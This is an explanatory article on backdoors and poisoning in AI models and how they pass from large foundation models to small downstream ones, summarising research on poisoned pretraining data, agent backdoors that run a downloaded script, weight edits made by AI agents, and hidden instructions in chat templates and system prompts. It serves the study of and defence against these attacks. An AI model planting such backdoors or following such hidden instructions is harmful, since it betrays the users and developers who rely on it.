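# How poisoned large models pass backdoors to the small models built from them

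## What are poisoning and backdoors, and how do small models depend on large ones?

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning model's training data. A model consists of numbers called weights, billions of them in larger models. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, so an adversary who can change the examples can change what the model does. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks in which the adversary tampers with the weights or the training process itself.

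The earliest attacks were crude. In 2006 researchers poisoned a system that produced signatures of computer worms. In 2008 others fed spam filters "spam" messages padded with words from ordinary mail until the filters began to block legitimate messages. Such damage lowers a system's overall accuracy, so an operator who monitors accuracy will usually notice it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a pattern or a topic. NIST dates the first backdoor attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues built BadNets. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to one they had chosen. The trained classifier gave that label to any image with the patch and handled other images normally. In their best-known demonstration, the images showed stop signs and the patch was a sticker.

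Attackers have more options with text than with images. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and separates concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from triggers that are properties of the text, such as its grammar or style. Attackers can also choose among many behaviours for the trigger to cause, such as a wrong label, a refusal, a slanted summary or compliance with a harmful request.

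### A backdoor in a sentiment classifier

Suppose that a shop trains a classifier to sort product reviews into positive and negative. It has 10,000 labelled reviews. An attacker takes 100 of the negative ones, adds the word "teacup" to each and relabels them as positive. The poison rate, meaning the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, is 1%. (All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.)

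A simple classifier shows why so few samples can be enough. It gives every word a score, adds the scores up, and labels a review "positive" if the total is above zero. The altered reviews are full of words like "broken" and "refund", but training can't fit them by giving those words positive scores, because the classifier would then get thousands of untouched reviews wrong. "Teacup" occurs almost nowhere else, so giving it a large positive score fits the altered reviews and barely affects the others. If an ordinary complaint has a total of −3 and "teacup" has a score of +7, adding the word raises the total to +4. With the standard conversion from totals to probabilities, the chance of "positive" rises from 5% to 98%. On reviews without the word, the classifier works as before. Neural networks are far more complicated, but training pushes them toward the same kind of solution.

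The shop now tests the classifier on 1,000 new reviews, half of them negative. For comparison, the table also gives results for a classifier the shop might have trained on the original data.

| Measure (illustrative numbers) | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy: all 1,000 reviews, unaltered | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Attack success rate: the 500 negative reviews with the trigger added | 7.8% | 96.0% |
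| False trigger rate: the same 500 reviews without the trigger | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour, here 480 negative reviews out of 500 that come out as positive. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which that behaviour appears anyway, here 40 out of 500. In symbols, let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, M the model, and F a function that returns 1 when an output shows the chosen behaviour and 0 when it does not. Over n test inputs:

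attack success rate = (1/n) Σ F(M(T(x)))

false trigger rate = (1/n) Σ F(M(x))

The sign of a backdoor is a gap between the attack success rate and the false trigger rate. A high attack success rate isn't enough, because a broken classifier that called every review positive would score 100% on both. The false trigger rate also shouldn't be expected to be zero, since it includes ordinary mistakes, and even the clean classifier calls 7.6% of the negative reviews positive. A shop that looked only at clean accuracy would see a loss of 0.4 points and probably not suspect a backdoor.

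When a model writes long answers, someone has to judge whether each one shows the backdoored behaviour. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They gave each model 300 such requests and used another language model to judge the answers. One backdoored model, published for research by its makers, gave harmful answers to 93.3% of the requests with the trigger and 12.7% without it, compared with about 1% for the unmodified model. By the usual standard, this backdoor is effective but not stealthy, because ordinary users who never typed the trigger would still see its effects.

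### Why small models remain in use

The most capable AI systems are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A downstream model is one that someone builds from a foundation model's weights (also called parameters), outputs or generated data. It is usually smaller than the foundation model, though there is no agreed line between large and small. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites upper limits for "small" of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, along with definitions based only on whether a model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware.

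Speed, running costs and privacy are all reasons to want a small model. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of software that picks out relations between people and things in a text, a model with 360 million parameters needed about 120 milliseconds per item on an ordinary desktop processor, with no graphics card. A developer pays for training once but for computation at every query, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that at billions of queries a day the running costs exceed the original investment. A hospital or law firm that may not be free to send its documents to another company's servers can run a small model on its own machines, although logs and telemetry can still leak what the model processes. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) lists biomedical and legal question answering among the common uses of small models, along with processing documents on phones and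 predicting faults in machinery.

Apple's current models show how closely small models can depend on large ones. In June 2026 Apple described a model with 3 billion parameters that runs on the device, and a larger one that has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's Amar Subramanya said the company had refined these models with outputs from Google's Gemini frontier models. So even when a phone runs a model without connecting to a server, the model's behaviour still depends partly on a much larger one that another company trained.

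### Four ways to build a small model from a large one

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to build on a foundation model. The developer takes the model's weights and continues training them on data for one task or field. This doesn't make the model smaller, so a developer who wants a small model starts from one of the smaller ones that a laboratory has released. Many developers use a cheaper variant called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Either way, training starts with everything the foundation model's weights contain.

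In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They observed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the probability of it being a carrot. A student can learn these differences from the teacher's full list of probabilities, but not from the label "BMW" alone.

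The effect was large on handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained a big network that made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one that made 146 when trained in the normal way. When they trained the smaller network to match the big one's probabilities as well, it made 74. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised most of the threes in the test, and after one correction for answering "3" too rarely, it got 98.6% of them right. A student can thus learn from its teacher how to handle inputs that it never saw in training. This matters for backdoors because a developer's own data will rarely contain an attacker's trigger.

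The probabilities come from logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every possible class or, in a language model, for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. Raising it above 1 flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities become large enough to influence the student.

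For language models the training objective is a mixture of two terms. In the notation of He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, it reads:

loss = (1 − α) · CE + α · KL

CE is the cross-entropy on the text, −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the student gave to the token x that actually came next. It is the ordinary objective for training a language model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p over the whole vocabulary:

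KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The KL term is zero when the two distributions agree. The full objective averages both terms over all positions in the text. When τ differs from 1, training multiplies the KL term by τ² to keep the two terms balanced. The weight α ranges from 0, which is ordinary training with no teacher, to 1, where the small model learns only from the teacher.

Suppose a sentence begins "The film was" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "good" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "awful" 0.1. The student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The KL term is then 0.6 · log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.13 with natural logarithms. If the text continues with "good", the cross-entropy is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. With α = 0.5, the loss is about 0.52, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

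In logit distillation, the student trains to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every token in the vocabulary at each position in a text. The student receives tens of thousands of numbers or more per position, including numbers for tokens that the teacher did not write and perhaps never would. The developer needs access to the teacher's logits, which in practice usually means the teacher's weights must be downloadable. The two models also need compatible vocabularies.

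Sequence distillation needs only text from the teacher, which the student trains on as if a person had written it. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and then trained the student on the translations. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that the student never receives the teacher's probabilities. In the film example, it receives the word "good" but no information that "awful" had a one in ten chance. To learn that, it would need enough samples from the same teacher for "awful" to appear at its natural rate. But the method works with any model that returns text, whoever owns it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning of its large R1 model on to smaller Qwen and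 Llama models. The makers of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families also used distillation to improve their smaller models.

The third route, training on synthetic data, overlaps with this one. Synthetic data is training data that a model generates, and *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, treats sequence distillation as a way of producing it. They differ in how much the large model supplies. In sequence distillation, it typically answers questions or translates sentences that the developer already has. A developer short of data can have the large model generate the inputs as well, such as several thousand complaints to an imaginary bank, each with a label, or pictures of road signs in fog. The model trained on this data need not resemble the generator, and may be a small image classifier that can't produce text.

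Compression makes a model smaller without a teacher and, in its simplest form, without new data. One method, quantization, stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a phone. Some developers first train the model to tolerate the rounding, as Apple did with its current family of models. Another method, pruning, removes weights that contribute little.

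In practice, developers combine these routes. A company might fine-tune a small open model on synthetic data from a large one, then quantize the result before releasing it, so a fault in someone else's model could enter at several points.

### The claim of a new paradigm

A compromised model is a large model that carries attacker-chosen behaviour in its weights or in its instructions. Instructions can carry such behaviour because of in-context learning, a large language model's ability to follow a pattern given in its prompt with no change to its weights. In *Exploitation and Mitigation*, a 2025 tutorial for data-mining researchers, Li, Tang and Ye argued that compromised models make possible a "new paradigm" of poisoning attacks.

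In the classic attack, the adversary needs access to the training data of the model he wants to corrupt. In their slides, Li and colleagues contrast this with an attack that requires no training, in which a malicious third party sits between the user and a large language model and inserts backdoor instructions into the prompt. They argue that because small models now learn from large ones, a weakness in a large model "can easily transfer" to the small models that interact with it. A teacher model with a backdoor can pass it to its student during distillation. A large model under malicious instructions can also write synthetic data that carries the backdoor to any model trained on it. The attacker therefore has to compromise the large model only once to affect small models whose training he never touches.

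Li and colleagues make the claim most strongly for federated learning, in which many clients keep their data and share only model updates with a server. They describe a "one-access" attack from outside, which they call fundamentally different from the classic kind, and say that standard defences designed for the classic kind may fall short. They list distillation, synthetic data and compression as ways small models benefit from large ones. They omit fine-tuning, which passes on the large model's weights more directly than any of these.

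A backdoor has reached a downstream model if the model's attack success rate is well above both its own false trigger rate and the same trigger's success rate in a small model built the same way from a clean foundation model. The attacker must also not have influenced the developer's own data, because that would be ordinary data poisoning. Some traits have no trigger and need a different test. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to it.

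## How does a large model become compromised?

The attacker in the review-classifier example altered 1% of the training data, which is easy with 10,000 reviews. But a large language model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens, and 1% of 260 billion tokens would be about 1.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. Newer experiments contradict the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker always needs a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. Some attacks avoid the training data altogether by changing a model's weights or just its prompt.

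### A fixed number of documents

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant. An outsider can tamper with pretraining data more easily than post-training data, because anyone can publish text on the web.

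In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

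The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, and it is low for coherent text and very high for random text. A rise of 50 was enough for the text to be visibly garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

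The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That number stays the same while the clean text around it grows with the model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

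The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but learned the backdoor about as well. As with "teacup", clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The researchers checked the result on a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Models that had read the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates, whatever the percentage. Packing many poisoned documents into one batch (the group of examples that a model processes between two updates of its weights) made the attack less efficient.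 The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, and that putting more poisoned documents in each batch uses them up without adding updates. The backdoor did slowly weaken when training continued on clean text alone.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

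The number of poisoned examples required stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, but it varies widely between backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a hidden tool call, meaning a request to run other software, into a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, whatever their share of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The clean examples taught the model to make the call only when the trigger was present. Without enough of them, the model would have made the call without the trigger often enough to expose the attack.

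Other behaviours need far less poisoned data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture, going over it up to six times. The trigger was a whole task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the attacker wanted the model to include a particular name, place, animal or year. The average attack success rate was only 38.8%, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in the configuration that suited the attacker best. Model size made no consistent difference. The percentage of poisoned data does matter in some attacks, such as one in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that worked best with 30% of the data poisoned and not at all with 100%.

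### A backdoor that survives post-training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training. This is a large gap, since nearly all the models people use have been post-trained. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried out both pretraining and post-training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. They did this in three stages: training on examples of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program can check.

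The backdoored behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script whenever he likes, so a single memorised command lets him do almost anything on the victim's machine.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The victim's own request can supply such a path, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything after training.

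Hu and colleagues also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents were transcripts of an assistant responding to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix. The prose worked much better. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7% after training on prose and 3.2% after training on transcripts. The researchers suggest that from transcripts the model learns a habit of response, which clean conversations later overwrite, while from prose it learns something more like a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts.

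The 92.7% needs some care. It counts a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. That is a fair measure of the danger from an agent that many people use many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The table gives both measures for the prose version after all post-training:

| Parameters | File-path trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | File-path trigger, single attempt | Rare-string trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, single attempt |
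|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Attack success rose with model size, although all three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. The trend may well continue in larger models, but 4 billion parameters is small by current standards, and success ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

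The backdoor was also well hidden. On prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so comparing test scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

The attack weakened sharply with less poison. At a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest model still produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. The exact figure is unreliable, because it comes from one training run with the rare string, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8%. With 250 documents, which had been enough for the gibberish attack, Hu and colleagues had no success in any run at any of the three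 model sizes.

This limits what one can conclude from Souly and colleagues' work. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments they weren't enough to compromise a finished agent. Hu and colleagues used a more complicated behaviour and also put their models through post-training, so it is hard to tell which of the two raised the number of documents needed. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that doing this for 250 documents would take 100,000 to 1 million web pages.

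### Changing the weights

An attacker who poisons training data depends on someone else's training run, so he can't check whether the poison worked or fix it if it didn't. An attacker who publishes a model can do both. He can download an open model, fine-tune it on as many poisoned examples as he likes, measure the attack success rate and false trigger rate, and keep adjusting the model until he is satisfied with both. Fendley and colleagues point out that he can even change the training objective.

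Many people could compromise an open model, because users often don't get it from the company that trained it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release weights at full precision, and members of the public make the quantized versions that most people run. In April 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, held more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for quantized versions. People often treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

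Fine-tuning requires data and some skill. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, and in November 2026 Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues showed in *TrojanMaxxing* that AI agents can do this on request. They used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to put backdoors into open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The agents weren't allowed to train anything, but they could read the weights, run the model on a few sample images, make edits, and get a score for the edited model's performance on images the agents hadn't seen.

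The targets were five models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. Three screen images for harmful content, and two read text in documents. The triggers were image changes too faint for a person to see. When the trigger was present, the screening models passed 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged, and the document readers gave the attacker's answer 78% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The edits changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights. No run cost more than $30, and Anthropic's safety filters blocked only one run.

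In the models that write out their answers, some of the edited weights reacted to the faint pattern, others passed the signal on, and the last ones pushed the model toward the attacker's answer. The agents mostly used parts of the network that were nearly inactive on normal images, which is why the models kept working.

Edits this concentrated can be detected in the weights. Dabholkar and colleagues had another AI agent read the weights without running the model, and the agent flagged every edited model and none of the clean ones. That is encouraging, though the agents that made the edits weren't trying to hide them from an audit. A backdoor from fine-tuning would probably be harder to find this way, because fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights.

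### Hidden instructions

A large language model can also act as if it had a backdoor when its training data and weights are both clean. Suppose the shop replaces its own classifier by paying a company to run its reviews through a large language model. The company adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before each review. In the prompt, the company describes the task, tells the model to treat any review containing "teacup" as positive, and gives a few worked examples of this rule. The model applies the rule to every review through in-context learning, and the shop sees only the model's answers.

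Li and colleagues contrast this training-free attack with the classic one, and their example uses GPT-4. The attacker can change the trigger by rewriting a sentence.

*Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of the attack in customised chatbots, such as the "GPTs" that OpenAI's users build by writing instructions in plain language. Users had made more than 3 million GPTs by then. Makers can keep their instructions private to protect their work, and a business that builds a GPT into its own product then can't check them.

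The researchers tested six models on five text-classification tasks. When GPT-4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, a rule about a single word gave the attack a 100% success rate and left the model's ordinary accuracy at 96%. On Mistral, a weaker model, the attack succeeded 82% to 90% of the time. These success rates slightly overstate the attack's effect, because with two equally common labels the target label would be right about half the time anyway. On a spam-detection task, though, the attack reached 100% on all six models.

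Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules triggered by grammatical patterns or topics rather than by a specific word, such as an instruction to treat all news about world affairs as negative. Nobody has to insert anything into the text, so a user who looks for strange words won't find any. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), the trigger is a writing style, and neither the users nor the company that deploys the model can see the system prompt.

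These attacks exploit the ability to follow instructions, which developers work hard to improve, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one.

An attacker can also hide instructions in a file that people download. Open chat models come with a chat template, a small program that combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single text that the model reads. The template runs on the user's machine at every query. Without changing the weights, Fogel and colleagues added a few lines to the template that check the latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it is there, insert an instruction before everything else.

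Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families, each with the original and the altered template and with and without the trigger. When the hidden instruction was to make plausible mistakes, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When it was to include a link to the attacker's website, the link appeared in about 90% of answers, and never appeared without both the altered template and the trigger. When the trigger is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so a developer running ordinary tests would find no difference.

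The attack was less reliable when the models had to complete tasks with tools. On one set of these tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal 61% and 69% of the time, but Qwen3-8B did so only 19%. Qwen3-8B reasons at length before acting, and in most of the failed attacks its reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of space before it was finished. Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as a safety feature, because when the attack succeeded, the model explicitly prioritized the hidden instruction in its reasoning.

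*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much the same attack on six open and three closed models and reached success rates of up to 100%. In both studies, the altered files got past Hugging Face's security scans. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to look for malicious templates, but it found only a small fraction.

### What the attacker must control

Fogel and colleagues compared several of these attacks by the access they require. The table below follows their approach and adds published weights.

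| Attack | What the attacker must control | What he can leave alone | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the documents or examples | The training process and the finished model | Weights |
| Fine-tuned or edited weights | A copy of the model that others will download | The original developer's data and training | Weights |
| Altered chat template | A copy of the model file that others will download | Training data, weights and the victim's servers | Template |
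| Hidden system prompt | The service between the user and the model | Training data and weights | Prompt |

Fogel and colleagues describe a steady decline in the access that attackers need, with training-time poisoning requiring the most. This is true of an attacker who has to get into a company's fine-tuning data, but it fits pretraining less well, since the attacker Hu and colleagues describe only publishes text on the web. He does need a lot of text, and he has to wait for someone to train on it. An attacker who controls a prompt gets his result at once, but only from people who use his service.

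Where the fault is also determines how long it lasts and who can inherit it. A backdoor in the weights stays there until further training removes it, and anyone who fine-tunes the model inherits it. A backdoor in a chat template survives restarts and copying of the file, but disappears if the user replaces the template. A hidden system prompt lasts only as long as the service uses it. If the shop stops paying the company and connects to the same large model directly, "teacup" has no special effect. A developer who fine-tunes that model's weights also inherits nothing from the prompt.

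The exception is when someone trains another model on the answers. Suppose the shop used the service to label 10,000 reviews and then trained a small classifier on the labels. If 100 of the negative reviews contained "teacup", the service would have marked those as positive, and the shop would have the same poisoned dataset that an attacker made by hand in the original example. The classifier could then learn the rule and keep it in its own weights after the prompt was gone.

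## Does a backdoor survive when users fine-tune a poisoned model?

When a developer downloads a poisoned model and trains it further on clean data, the training sometimes removes the backdoor. Whether it does depends mostly on how much of the model the developer retrains and on whether the attacker designed the backdoor to survive retraining.

### Poisoned encoders

An attack is easiest when the developer changes none of the downloaded weights. For example, a developer building a traffic sign classifier can use someone else's image encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. The developer runs labelled pictures through the encoder and trains only a small network, called a head, on the features.

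Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, poisoned such encoders without touching the developer's data or training. Their attacker needs a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images, and a picture of the class that he wants triggered images to end up in, such as a photo of a priority sign from the internet. They call this picture the reference input. Writing h₀ for the clean encoder and h for the poisoned copy, the attacker trains h toward three goals at once:

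1. h(x with trigger) ≈ h(reference), for every image x in his collection
2. h(reference) ≈ h₀(reference)
3. h(x) ≈ h₀(x), for images without the trigger

The first goal creates the backdoor. The second keeps the reference image's embedding where a clean encoder would put it, so the developer's classification head will still classify the image as a priority sign. The third keeps the encoder useful on ordinary images.

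Suppose a poisoned encoder gives each image only two features (the numbers are invented). Stop signs come out near (1, 3) and priority signs, including the reference, near (4, 1). The developer trains a head on clean pictures, and it learns to subtract the second feature from the first and output "priority" if the result is positive. A stop sign scores 1 − 3 = −2 and a priority sign scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the head classifies both correctly. Then someone adds the trigger, a small white square, to a picture of a stop sign. The encoder returns (3.9, 1.2), so the head computes 3.9 − 1.2 = 2.7 and outputs "priority". Almost any head that classifies the reference correctly would make the same mistake, because the triggered stop sign has nearly the same features as a priority sign.

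On real traffic signs, the attack success rate was 98.6%, compared with 2.8% for the same trigger on a clean encoder. Accuracy on ordinary images was 82.3% with the poisoned encoder and 81.8% with the clean one. Across six pairings of pretraining data and task, the success rate ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. Jia and colleagues also poisoned an encoder released by Google and the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The success rate for these encoders was at least 98.9% on every task.

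The attack fails if the developer's head misclassifies the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photos of trucks as references. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the head misclassified the other two, and success fell to 11.6% and 0.2%. In the two-feature example, an unusual priority sign at (1.5, 2.5) used as the reference would score −1, so the trigger would make the head label every image "stop". An attacker can guard against this by using several references, and all three trucks together gave 99.2%. The attacker must also guess which tasks and classes developers will want, although one encoder can carry separate triggers for several tasks.

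### The first poisoned language models

In these experiments the encoder stayed as the attacker had made it. People who adapt language models often retrain all the weights, which is a harder test for a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested this on BERT, a Google model then a common starting point for text classifiers. They poisoned BERT's weights, fine-tuned the whole model on clean film reviews, and inserted rare trigger words into negative reviews. The model classified 100% of these reviews as positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. The attack also worked with the names of five technology companies as triggers, so a company could use such an attack to improve its own ratings.

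The attacker didn't need the user's exact data. When Kurita and colleagues prepared the attack on a different set of film reviews, plain poisoning succeeded only 14.5% of the time, but a version designed to survive fine-tuning succeeded 99.8% of the time. Spam filters were harder to attack, perhaps because spam is so easy to recognize. The success rate was about 60% at best unless the attack also ruined the filter.

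Kurita and colleagues still had to know the task, but Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, did not. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words, so they gave it random words as the correct answers whenever a sentence contained a trigger. The model learned to produce useless representations of triggered text, whatever the task. After clean fine-tuning on ten tasks, performance on triggered text dropped by roughly 20% to 100%, while on clean text it usually fell by less than 1%. With triggers, film-review accuracy fell from 92% to 51%, about the same as guessing. A version of the attack that used antonyms instead of random words had almost no effect, probably because antonyms fit into the same sentences.

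*UOR* (2023) points out that BadPre disrupts a model but can't steer it to a chosen label. Shen, Ji and colleagues came closer in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), using a method much like BadEncoder's. They trained BERT to give the same fixed output representation for any text containing a given trigger. The fine-tuned model assigns that representation some label, but the attacker can only find out which one by testing the finished model. To improve his chances of reaching the label he wants, he can plant several triggers whose representations are far apart. Eight triggers reached an average of 95% of the labels in a news task with four topics and 68% in a task with nine classes.

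### Why clean data often leaves a backdoor in place

If the shop continued training its poisoned classifier on reviews without "teacup", the word would keep its score of +7. The numbers that represent a rare word inside a language model also stay roughly the same during fine-tuning, which is why Kurita and colleagues chose rare triggers.

Most of a neural network's weights are shared by all words, however, so clean training can damage a backdoor by accident. Kurita and colleagues worked out the effect of a single training step. Let L_b be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_c the loss on the user's clean data. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Then, for small steps:

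change in L_b ≈ −η · (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of the backdoor's loss, ∇L_b, is (2, 0). If the gradient of the clean loss, ∇L_c, is (0, 3), their dot product is 0 and the fine-tuning step does not change the backdoor. If ∇L_c is (−1, 3), the product is −2, and with a learning rate η of 0.1 the backdoor's loss rises by 0.2, which weakens the backdoor. If the product is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The attack that survived fine-tuning so well penalized negative products when planting the backdoor.

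A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when its trigger is common in the clean data. Shen and colleagues used "the" as a trigger and fine-tuned on 8,000 clean reviews in which it occurred 40,124 times. Adding the word fewer than two more times, on average, still flipped a review's label. The model seems to have reacted only when a text contained enough instances of "the", so training on ordinary reviews did little to weaken the backdoor. The backdoor triggered by "bad", a word that matters a great deal in judging reviews, weakened much more and needed almost 15 insertions.

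### What weakens a backdoor

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate helps weaken the backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate to two and a half times its usual value, attack success fell from 100% to 65%, and accuracy on clean reviews dropped by about two points.

More fine-tuning data also helps remove a backdoor, but only in large amounts. In Shen and colleagues' tests, most triggers kept working until the fine-tuning set reached about 128,000 reviews, and 512,000 reviews neutralised the attack. Training on the same 8,000 reviews 25 times weakened the triggers in the early passes but made little difference after that. Most of the text-classification datasets they found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples.

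Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which layers hold it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that ordinary fine-tuning tends to erase backdoors in a model's later layers, so its attack places them in the first layers.

LoRA offers much less protection than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The weights it adds could in principle cancel a backdoor, but training on clean data does little to make them do so. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a test on a LLaMA model in which the attack success rate was 14.2% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA. The gap was smaller in other tests, but the attack still succeeded more often after LoRA. Small developers are especially exposed because they have the most reason to choose LoRA, which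 is cheaper.

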